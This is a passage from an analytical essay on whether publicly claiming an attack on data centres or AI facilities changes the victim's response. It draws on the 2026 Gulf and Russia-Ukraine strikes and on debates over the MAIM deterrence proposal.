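A conviction could have some of the same effect as a claim of responsibility. Meduza quotes the international law expert Clemens Fischer, who expects Germany to find it "very difficult to continue supporting Ukraine unconditionally" if the court establishes that the Ukrainian government was involved. The German lawyer Jens Ferner is less confident that a verdict would settle the matter. He told DW's *Germany* (2026) that without comprehensive intelligence the courts are poorly placed to decide where the order came from, and some people still suspect a Russian deception. An official Ukrainian admission would quickly resolve most of that dispute.

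The suspects have less legal protection because the attack was covert. The Federal Court of Justice held that immunity for acts on behalf of a state does not cover covert violence that infringes another state's sovereignty. It also held that saboteurs who look like civilians are not lawful combatants, even if they belong to an army. Attacking openly in uniform would have removed the objection about combatant status, but the court also considered the pipelines civilian objects, which no soldier may lawfully attack. Although the charges exploded in international waters, the court found that the sabotage infringed German sovereignty because the pipelines end in Germany and stopped working there too.

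### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Suppose that four attacks on a data centre differ only in the weapon used and whether the attacking state claims responsibility. In each case, the data centre loses the same servers for the same six weeks, nobody dies, and the victim's government and its voters know for certain which state was responsible.

| | Unclaimed | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
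| **Cyber** | If the claim matters: weak response. If the weapon matters: weak. If harm, place or stakes matter: moderate. | If the claim matters: strong response. If the weapon matters: weak. If harm, place or stakes matter: moderate. |
| **Physical** | If the claim matters: weak response. If the weapon matters: strong. If harm, place or stakes matter: moderate. | If the claim matters: strong response. If the weapon matters: strong. If harm, place or stakes matter: moderate. |

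The most informative comparison is between a claimed hack and an unclaimed missile strike. The victim will respond more strongly to the hack if the claim matters more, and to the missile strike if the weapon does. An equal response would suggest either that harm, place or stakes determine the response, or that the claim and the weapon matter equally and cancel out. Comparing an unclaimed hack with a claimed missile strike could settle which explanation is right. Alone, however, that second comparison would reveal little about whether the claim or the weapon matters more, because both predict a stronger response to the missile. Most historical comparisons are roughly of this second kind. The MAIM proposal treats physical attack as a separate step on its ladder of escalation, so its supporters have a particular interest in the answer.

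Few governments have openly claimed a destructive cyberattack on a powerful rival, so researchers would have to run an experiment. A survey would need about 230 people in each cell for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Kreps and Schneider found between cyber and conventional attacks. Officials would make better subjects than the public, but there are fewer of them and they usually decide in groups. In teams of five, 580 players would make only 116 decisions, or 29 in each cell, and the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 36 points or more between two cells.

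## Open attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

Two wars in 2026 offer a rough substitute for that experiment, which nobody has run. Governments bombed data centres repeatedly, sometimes announcing it the same day and sometimes saying nothing. The first attack came in the Gulf in March. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says it is believed to be the first deliberate targeting of data centres from the air in any conflict.

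### Amazon and Oracle in the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and triggered fire-suppression systems, whose water did more damage. In September, AWS concluded that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the three sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.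 Most customers had restored their services elsewhere.

Iran's explanation came through Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. Within days it said on Telegram that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to learn what part such centres played in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The claim is odd because, according to RUSI, the drones' direct hits were in the UAE, and debris damaged the Bahrain site. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) dates a claim by the Guards about Bahrain to 4 March, but it is unclear whether the claim refers to the earlier damage or to a second strike.

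RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf states and disrupt daily life there. AWS declined to comment on the Fars statement. The American military ran some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude, but Kahn reports that it is not publicly known whether the attacks affected any of it.

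On 31 March the Guards threatened 18 companies by name, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, accusing them of supplying the data used to find and assassinate Iranians. On 2 April the Guards announced on X that they had struck "the data centres of two American companies", Oracle's in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, in response to the killing of Iranians. Amazon was not among the 18, but it was on a list of "legitimate targets" that the Tasnim news agency published after the March strikes. According to Tasnim, the Guards said they had destroyed the Bahrain site. bne IntelliNews could not find independent confirmation of either strike, and neither company commented at first.

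Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 18 June that was meant to end the war, but American attacks resumed on 8 July, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over the next day. On 19 July news media reported an American strike on the construction site of a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin in Iran. The Guards then said they had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain in response, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026), a 21 July report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The Jerusalem Post dates the claim to 20 July and adds Tasnim's version, in which several cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure. Bahrain confirmed it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say whether anything had got through.

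Iran's claims became more explicit as the evidence of damage became weaker. Amazon described the damage from the March strikes, and Iran explained them through a news agency. In April and July the Guards named the company, the place and the reason, but no outside source has confirmed that they hit anything. An Associated Press survey of attacks on data centres, published in Fortune as *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), mentioned only the three March sites in Iran's case. The later claims may still be true, since a cloud company has commercial reasons to say little about damage. But a government can also acknowledge an attack that failed or exaggerate one that did little, and the victim can leave the claim unchallenged by refusing to confirm it.

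### Sharif University, 6 April

No one claimed the attack in this war that looks most like an attempt to set back an AI programme. Early on 6 April, an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. In an open letter, the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, blamed the United States and Israel and said that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). In *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, Hearst (2026) describes the target as an AI centre whose staff had spent two years training models in Persian. A student who worked there told her that the strike had destroyed most of the equipment and that the centre had no military connection.

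Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike on Sharif that day, according to *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Boston Globe, and no later claim is known. Israel had claimed a strike on another university, saying that it had hit buildings used to develop missiles and chemical weapons, so it was willing to claim an attack on a campus when it had a military reason to give. It could have given one for Sharif too. A student newsletter said that parts of the campus under attack were used for drone research, and the Iranian cybersecurity specialist Amir Rashidi thought the university probably had a dual role, though he added that everything in Iran does. Israel may have stayed silent because it was not the attacker, because it thought the reason too weak to defend, or because it did not comment on every target in a large bombing campaign.

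When two countries bomb a third together, each has some deniability. Iranians had no doubt that one of two enemies had hit the campus, but they could not be sure which. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, accused the United States of dropping a bunker-buster bomb. The uncertainty probably made little difference to Iran's response, since it was already fighting both. Tajrishy asked universities abroad to condemn the strike. When the Guards next claimed an attack on a data centre, in July, they gave Darkhovin as the reason.

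### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine began hitting data centres regularly four and a half years into Russia's full-scale invasion. The table lists the attacks whose dates are known.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Russia | Sites in Kyiv and three regions | Not known |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage; services ran from backup sites |
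| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several television channels off the air |
| 27 September (date of claim) | Russia | Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Loss of military internet, according to Russia |
| 30 September | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | Not known |
| 6 October (date of claim) | Russia | Parkovy, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolsky sites | Not known |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
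| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site disabled |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 11 October | Russia | Unnamed data centres, with ports and ships | Not known |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Extent of damage undisclosed |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Extent of damage undisclosed |
| 22 November (date of claim) | Russia | MKM Telecom | Hits on server rooms, according to Russia |
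| 2 December | Russia | Regional data centre, Dnipro | Not known |
| 3 December (date of claim) | Russia | Data centre in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv | Not known |

Russia openly claimed its attacks in Defence Ministry statements that often named the company. The earliest may be the 11 September statement, reported by the Russian technology site CNews. It listed among the targets a Kyiv data centre that the ministry said processed intelligence. The ministry has repeated this reason with small variations. In Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026), it called De Novo one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic on the army's behalf. Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) relays the ministry's announcement from two days before the first Yandex strike.

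The ministry also mocked the victims. It said that its drones had forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), and posted a picture of a drone with the same phrase and the comment "Mandatory!" Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that all infrastructure was at risk, had been before, and would be until the war ended, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). If he meant it, his government saw data centres as one more kind of infrastructure to protect and did not think Russia had crossed a new line.

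Ukraine responded on 8 October with a drone attack on the Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company, and the site housed two of its supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Nobody was injured. In *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70 per cent of normal and that the company at first publicly acknowledged only a power outage. By 11 October, drones had hit two more Yandex sites.

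President Zelensky claimed responsibility for the first strike the same day. "We hit back," he told journalists, but said he could not give all the details. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that Russia had by then damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies in about two weeks. Zelensky's statement is less precise than the Russian ones, but he acknowledged the attack by publicly saying "we" about a named type of target.

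KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* calls Sberbank's Balakovo site the biggest data centre in Russia and describes the strike on it as part of a series that appeared to target Russia's plans for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations says the site was still under construction. Ukraine said the October campaign was retaliation, so the idea that it was aimed at Russian AI is an inference from the choice of targets.

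Russia continued to claim attacks after October. On 22 November its Defence Ministry announced a drone strike on the server rooms of MKM Telecom, saying it wanted to disrupt Ukrainian logistics and communications, according to the state broadcaster's news site Vesti. On 2 December the ministry claimed a strike on a regional data centre that, according to the state agency RIA Novosti, gave the Ukrainian army communications and fast internet for processing intelligence. CNews places the centre in Dnipro and adds that the army used it to process satellite images. The next day the ministry claimed the attack in Vyshhorod, the military television channel Zvezda reported.

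Russian attacks continued, but their number is less certain. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) used Defence Ministry reports to count strikes on five centres on six occasions in October. Its list leaves out all four centres that the ministry had named on 6 October, so the total should be at least nine centres. Both figures rely on the ministry's claims, which are poor evidence that a drone reached the right building.

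Ukraine's campaign seems to have slowed, since reports of new strikes on Russian data centres largely stop after October. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* describes one more strike, on a site that reportedly holds tax databases. The October attacks led Russian companies to look for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*.

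### Whether the replies matched

Ukraine's reply is the only clear case of a state answering an attack on a data centre by attacking one itself. Both sides used drones, but Ukraine's attack did far more harm. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russian law requires companies to keep data at home, so the outages in Russia reached banks, ride-hailing apps and the arbitration courts. Most experts consulted by the Associated Press expected repairs to take months, if not years. Replying in kind may therefore appeal to a state whose enemy is more vulnerable to the same type of attack.

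Another possible explanation is that the Yandex strikes continued an existing campaign against Russia's economy. Ukraine was already bombing refineries and the warehouses of online retailers, and *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the data centres within this effort to hurt the economy through Russia's largest businesses. Ukraine might have attacked the data centres next in any case, and used the Russian strikes as a justification. The four weeks between Russia's announcement of 11 September and the attack on Sasovo are consistent with either explanation, because planning a long-range raid takes time.

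Iran said it was attacking data centres in retaliation for other kinds of attack. It said that it hit Amazon in July because the United States had hit the nuclear construction site at Darkhovin, though the two targets had little in common except that both were expensive civilian projects. In April it gave the killing of Iranians as its reason. That had some logic, since the Guards accused American technology companies of helping to find the victims, but it did not involve any attack on an Iranian data centre. Iran could not easily have attacked the large data centres in the United States, which were far out of range, but American-owned buildings in the Gulf were closer and poorly defended. The July claim also came during a much larger wave of attacks, in which the Guards said they had destroyed a radar and a fighter aircraft in Jordan, so it is hard to treat the attack on the data centre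 as a separate, measured response to Darkhovin.

There is also little evidence that a claim widened either war. In the Gulf, the attack of 1 March came on the second day of the war, when Iran was already striking the countries that hosted American forces. The July claim cannot explain why the ceasefire collapsed, because Trump had declared an end to it twelve days before Sputnik's report. No press account links a particular American attack to the data centres.

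Russia's reaction to Zelensky's claim was mild, at least in public. On 13 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Yandex was taking urgent measures to deal with the damage and that the government was discussing it, according to Vesti. At the same briefing he said that contacts over a truce on energy targets were continuing, Profile magazine reported. Russia claimed new strikes on Ukrainian data centres on 11 October, in Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026), but it had claimed similar strikes on 6 October, before Ukraine had hit any of Yandex's data centres, so it is difficult to tell whether the later strikes were a reply.

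The wars spread to a new class of target. Benson writes that data centres had not been part of Ukraine's campaign before October, and by the end of that month both sides were hitting them. This was escalation in the strict sense only if either side had regarded data centres as off limits, and Koretskyi's remarks suggest that his government had not. Other events probably mattered more to escalation. On the day of the first Yandex strike, Zelensky also answered questions about Russian attacks on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people, and he promised a response to those too.

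### How far the evidence reaches

The main weakness of these cases as evidence is that the countries were already at war. In the earlier peacetime example, the victim faced a 10 per cent risk of a wider war that would do 50 in harm, an expected loss of 5. A claim led it to retaliate by raising the value of retaliation from 3 to 6. A country already at war suffers much of that harm whether or not it retaliates. If retaliation risks only 10 in further harm, at the same 10 per cent probability, the expected loss falls to 1, and the victim retaliates with or without a claim. On these numbers, a researcher could study every attack of 2026 and find that claims made no difference, even if they would determine whether a victim retaliates in peacetime.

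People also learn less from a claim of responsibility in an open war. Ukrainians did not need the Defence Ministry to tell them who was sending drones to Kyiv, and their government could not have passed off a burning data centre as an accident. There is also no good unclaimed case to compare with the claimed ones. Sharif is the closest, but it differs from the Amazon sites in its attacker, owner and use, and the suspected attackers were bombing Iran daily.

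Most of the buildings also had little to do with advanced AI. The Amazon sites ran banking and consumer apps and may also have hosted military work, while the Ukrainian sites named by Russia mostly belonged to telecommunications and hosting companies. None of the sites belonged to a frontier AI developer in the United States or China. No attacker said it was trying to slow a rival's AI, which would be the motive for an attack under MAIM, whether the state declared it or hid it.

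Of these attacks, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex hit the hardware most like that of a leading AI facility. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the data centres hit housed all three of the company's supercomputers, which ran on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace because of export restrictions. Mikhail Klimarev, the head of a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that the October strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Russia was already behind the United States and China, by three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university, and the Council expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global competition. The machines would not have won Russia that competition, so its restraint after losing them is weak evidence of how a leading AI power would respond to a similar attack.

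The closest case on the question of ownership is Stargate UAE, which Iran has explicitly threatened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. G42 is building it for a group of American companies that includes OpenAI, one of the leading AI developers. The campus was originally meant to cover ten square miles, but by September the Emirati authorities were reportedly reviewing the plan after the Iranian attacks. If so, Iran may have delayed a major AI project without hitting it. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the region and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

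## What a first acknowledged strike on a rival's AI facilities would do

All the known attacks on data centres in 2026 came in wars that had already begun. A strike by the United States or China on the other's AI programme would differ because the two countries are at peace. Analysts in Washington have started to discuss such a strike in print. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS, urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Its author, Jacob Stokes, wrote that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the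 idea as widely criticised and reckless.

### A ladder with no step for a claim

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in 2025. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, so rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They wanted to turn the urge to sabotage into a stable system of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

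The MAIM escalation ladder has three thresholds: covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic attack. Covert sabotage could mean spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Overt sabotage could mean a cyberattack that shuts down a data centre. An attack counts as overt if people can see it, even if every government denies it. The ladder ranks attacks by visibility and weapon, and has no step at which a government accepts responsibility. A government could claim an attack at any level, but the effect of the claim would depend on the level.

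| Threshold | What outsiders see without a claim | What a claim would add |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Nothing, or an ordinary failure | The news that there was an attack at all |
| Overt sabotage | A shutdown, with several possible culprits | The attacker's identity |
| Kinetic attack | Destruction, usually with an obvious culprit | Little information, but a public challenge |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want each state's readiness to sabotage a dangerous AI project to be common knowledge, so that neither mistakes an attack on a project for something bigger. This is hard to combine with the use of cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion, which they value because such attacks can stop a project with little diplomatic damage.

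A state can, up to a point, deter rivals with a capability while keeping its details secret. Nuclear submarines deter because rivals know they are at sea, even though almost nobody knows where. Secrecy becomes a problem once the state attacks. If sabotage makes a model turn out badly for no apparent reason, the developer will look for a bug, and its government will learn nothing about what the attacker is willing to tolerate.

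According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM would not work as nuclear deterrence has, partly because victims may be unable to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out. This seems right about the fear of a first attack. But they also write that when other communication has failed, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Such a message works only if the victim realises that someone attacked it, and why.

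A simple game illustrates the drawback of stealth. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China, beginning with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each country gets 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. In a single round, each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

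If the game may continue, each country can threaten to abandon restraint for good once it catches the other. A country that commits sabotage then gains 1 now and, if the victim notices, loses 2 in every later year. With an even chance each year that the game goes on, the expected number of later years is one, so the threat restrains both countries only if victims notice at least half of all sabotage. Stealth therefore undermines the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce. Claiming an attack would support that restraint, because the victim cannot miss a claim, but the same threat makes the attack more dangerous once the attacker has claimed it.

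A private claim of responsibility might be a reasonable compromise. The attacker could tell the rival government which project it had disrupted and why, without telling its public. According to CNAS, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which could in principle carry such a message. The rival would still have to understand the message. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If people can misread each other this badly in a simulation, an unexplained fault in a training run would be a very poor warning.

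Most of the argument over MAIM concerns escalation in general rather than acknowledgement. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Mazarr later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible". These criticisms would apply whether or not the attacker meant to acknowledge the strike.

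A few writers get closer by discussing attribution. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks possible attacks by severity and puts "unattributed sabotage" between cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND says the response to an attack is shaped by how destructive and outrageous it is and by how clearly the victim can trace it. Neither of them asks what changes when an attacker admits to something the victim has already traced, and nor do Hendrycks and Khoja. Carson asks that question about proxy wars and covert operations, as do Cormac and Aldrich.

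### What is unusual about AI facilities

A large training run can disappoint without sabotage. Suppose a rival spoils one run in twenty, and one in five of the rest disappoints for ordinary reasons. Of every 100 runs, 5 then disappoint because of sabotage and 19 for ordinary reasons, so a developer with a disappointing model should put the chance of sabotage at about 21 per cent. Few leaders would order airstrikes on that evidence. But once officials expect sabotage, they may also suspect it in the 19 runs that disappointed for ordinary reasons.

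Neighbours, customers and satellite operators can all see a burning data centre. Its owner may at first blame a faulty battery, but missile fragments would quickly establish the real cause.

Private companies own most American AI facilities, and a company may disclose an attack before its government has decided what to say. It might disclose the attack to explain a missed launch, or hide it to reassure investors, as Yandex did when it at first admitted only a power outage. A rule the American securities regulator adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, with an exception for national security. Two governments that wanted to keep an attack secret would therefore need the cooperation of private companies. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled than America's, so Beijing could probably keep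 such a secret longer than Washington.

Some sites are in third countries. A strike on the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would hit computers serving American companies on Emirati soil, and the two governments might disagree about what to say publicly. The Emirates might want to call it an accident to reassure investors while Washington wanted to name the attacker, or the other way round. Foreign sites may also tempt an attacker because it can damage an American programme without crossing the American border, a very conspicuous threshold.

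A claim of software sabotage can do damage even if it is false. Delaney points out that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim that it had, and that this could stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. A developer may spend months checking a model that a rival government says it has corrupted, whereas a government that admits burning down a substation does not add to the damage. Because an attacker can gain from a false claim, the victim has a reason to doubt a true one, and a claim that the victim may not believe makes a poor escalation threshold.

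Owners can also change which attacks are worth trying. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres (quoted in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430*, 2025). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would build American strategy around such resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, at least about hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should keep cyber defences below the highest level so that rivals do not turn to physical attacks.

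If a network can survive quiet sabotage, a determined rival is left with only large, visible attacks, which are the hardest to deny. Better protection could therefore make attacks rarer but make those that still happen more likely to be acknowledged.

### Three attacks that each cost six months

Suppose an American developer is close to automating its own research, and China can delay it for six months by spoiling a training run, setting fire to a power station, or firing a missile at a data centre and acknowledging the strike. In practice, spoiling a training run might cause a shorter delay than the other two because, as Mueller notes, attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

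If China spoils the training run and nobody notices, the American government has no decision to make and loses nothing by staying silent. The developer looks for the fault, perhaps dismisses somebody, and trains the model again. China has gained six months, but the United States has learned nothing from the attack, so China must either do the same thing next time or explain itself. The two sides have not settled on a limit to the conflict, because the United States does not know it has begun. If an engineer finds the intrusion a year later, the American government has to wonder how many other failures had the same cause, and it may respond to a suspected campaign rather than to the one attack it has found.

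Everyone nearby sees the fire at the power station, and the developer's customers notice the outage. Investigators may need weeks to establish arson and much longer to connect it to Beijing. Until then, the president can truthfully say that the investigation continues, so staying silent is easy at first, but it gets harder with each leak from the utility, the insurers or the developer. Washington could expel diplomats, charge the suspects, impose sanctions, or damage something similar in China without admitting it. Germany has so far left the Nord Stream sabotage to its courts, and the United States could do the same.

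The two governments could settle at the level of unclaimed sabotage that kills nobody. Both could recognise this limit, but neither could fully control whether it held. A power station that supplies an AI facility also supplies homes and hospitals, so an attacker that meant to harm only an AI programme might kill patients. American officials could also mistake a fire at the station for the start of an attack on the grid before an invasion of Taiwan. That fear would not be foolish, since Mueller thinks either country might attack the other's AI sector in a war over Taiwan.

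Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because of American sensors and because so few states could carry out such an attack. The president would be under great pressure to respond even if China did not acknowledge the strike. By acknowledging it, China would also be publicly stating that it attacked on purpose and believed it had the right to. Open military retaliation would then be the most likely response, though it need not be large.

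An equal strike on a Chinese data centre would be the obvious place to stop, because its symmetry helps make it a focal point. If the United States was a year ahead, a six-month delay would halve its lead, and an equal delay to China would restore it. However, Mueller doubts that threatening an equal response would deter the first attack, because a state that is losing the race may happily lose its own AI sector in exchange for destroying its rival's. He thinks deterrence would probably require threatening greater harm. An American president who accepted this argument would have a reason to do more damage than the first strike did.

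These three attacks also differ in visibility and weapon, so it is more useful to imagine that the attacker had claimed the first two. Claiming the fire at the power station would turn an unsolved crime into an attack by a named government, even though the physical damage would be the same. A claim would change far less after a missile strike on American soil, the case people usually imagine. Acknowledgment itself might therefore have the largest effect if the first acknowledged attack were sabotage, which the means-based firebreak between cyber and physical attacks would otherwise help to keep limited.

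The sequence would be different if the United States attacked China. Chinese censors could suppress news of a spoiled training run or a fire more easily than American officials could. But if an American president claimed the attack on television, foreign governments would hear of it at once, and so, probably, would many Chinese citizens. Beijing would therefore lose more of its freedom to stay silent than Washington would if China claimed an attack on the United States.

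### What the victim would concede by doing nothing

The main reason to expect a threshold is that the justification for such a strike would still apply after the strike. The United States did not need to strike Soleimani again after killing him, but an AI developer can rebuild. If a strike delays a project by six months, a government that publicly justified it as necessary to stop a dangerous project has given a reason to hit the replacement too. A victim that does not respond to an unclaimed fire has lost some equipment, but one that does not respond to a claimed strike also seems to accept that a foreign government may decide how far its AI research can go.

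The attacker would also need a legal argument, and the usual one, that it was preempting an imminent attack, would fit badly. Mueller notes that such preemption may be legal, but that preventive war usually is not. A government that acknowledged its strike would have to argue either that the rival's AI project was itself something like an armed attack or that the law should change. Hendrycks and Khoja lean towards the first position, writing that a state could consider a bid for dominance through superintelligence an act of war. They expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify sabotage at home and abroad. If they are right, the first acknowledged strike would be an early test of the new norm.

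Claiming a strike makes the attacker's demand clearer but also harder to accept, which is a further problem for MAIM because the proposal works best if the victim backs down. Delaney thinks that American hawks might see giving in as weakness, but adds that a president could present a slowdown as a response to the country's own safety concerns. That explanation would be quite easy to give after an unexplained failure and possible after an unclaimed fire. It would be very hard to give a week after Beijing had announced a missile strike and demanded the same slowdown.

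On the other hand, a heavier penalty might deter more. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Rehman and colleagues that halting an AI programme is about as bad as losing it to sabotage. If so, a developer has little to lose by racing. Suppose a developer that races has a 10 per cent chance of success, worth 100, and is otherwise sabotaged, and that halting and being sabotaged are both worth nothing. Racing is then worth 10. If sabotage also brings a penalty of C, racing is worth 10 − 0.9C, and the developer's government prefers to halt once C is above about 11. Public humiliation could be part of C, but it would also give that government more reason to retaliate, so the attacker would gain stronger deterrence but face a more dangerous reply if deterrence failed.

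Hendrycks and Khoja would add that a racing state can face costs even if no one claims an attack. If it believes the threat of sabotage, it has to pay for protection even if no sabotage occurs, which leaves less for research.

### Whether the stakes would swamp the claim

Leaders who would consider such an attack may already hold beliefs that make acknowledgement unimportant. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Its framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Acknowledgement is not one of them, though it could affect the costs. In Clark's account, the paper finds attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring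 explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if change is rapid and being first brings a lasting reward.

A victim that shares those beliefs would have strong reasons to retaliate whether or not anyone claimed the attack. It would have lost time in a contest that it thinks will settle its future, and it would have to expect another attack soon. Under the retaliation rule, a claim would then make no difference. A claim would also make no difference if the victim feared nuclear war enough to tolerate even an announced strike.

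James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability created by nuclear weapons, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures over who gets it first. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Claiming responsibility for a strike could matter more if leaders on both sides agree with Fearon. They would have a valuable programme to protect but no reason to think that a difference of six months would decide their country's survival, so their response could depend on how the attack looked.

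*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised on the American response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If real officials behaved the same way, they might decide on retaliation before investigators had identified a culprit or the attacker had said anything. This is an inference from the exercise, which did not test attacks on AI facilities, claimed or unclaimed.

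It is also unclear which country would strike. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) describes a game in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* likewise describes MAIM as an argument about a country whose rival may soon be impossible to resist. But *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later RAND version of the Burdette and Demelash study, finds that countries are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

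Whether a country acknowledges a strike could depend on whether it is stronger or weaker than its rival. A leader defending a monopoly might want to announce its strike, because it would be enforcing a rule it wants others to obey. A weaker country trying to slow the leader has more to fear from retaliation, and so more reason to keep quiet. If both guesses are right, most acknowledged strikes would come from the stronger side, and victims might hold back because they are weak rather than because the attacker acknowledged the strike.

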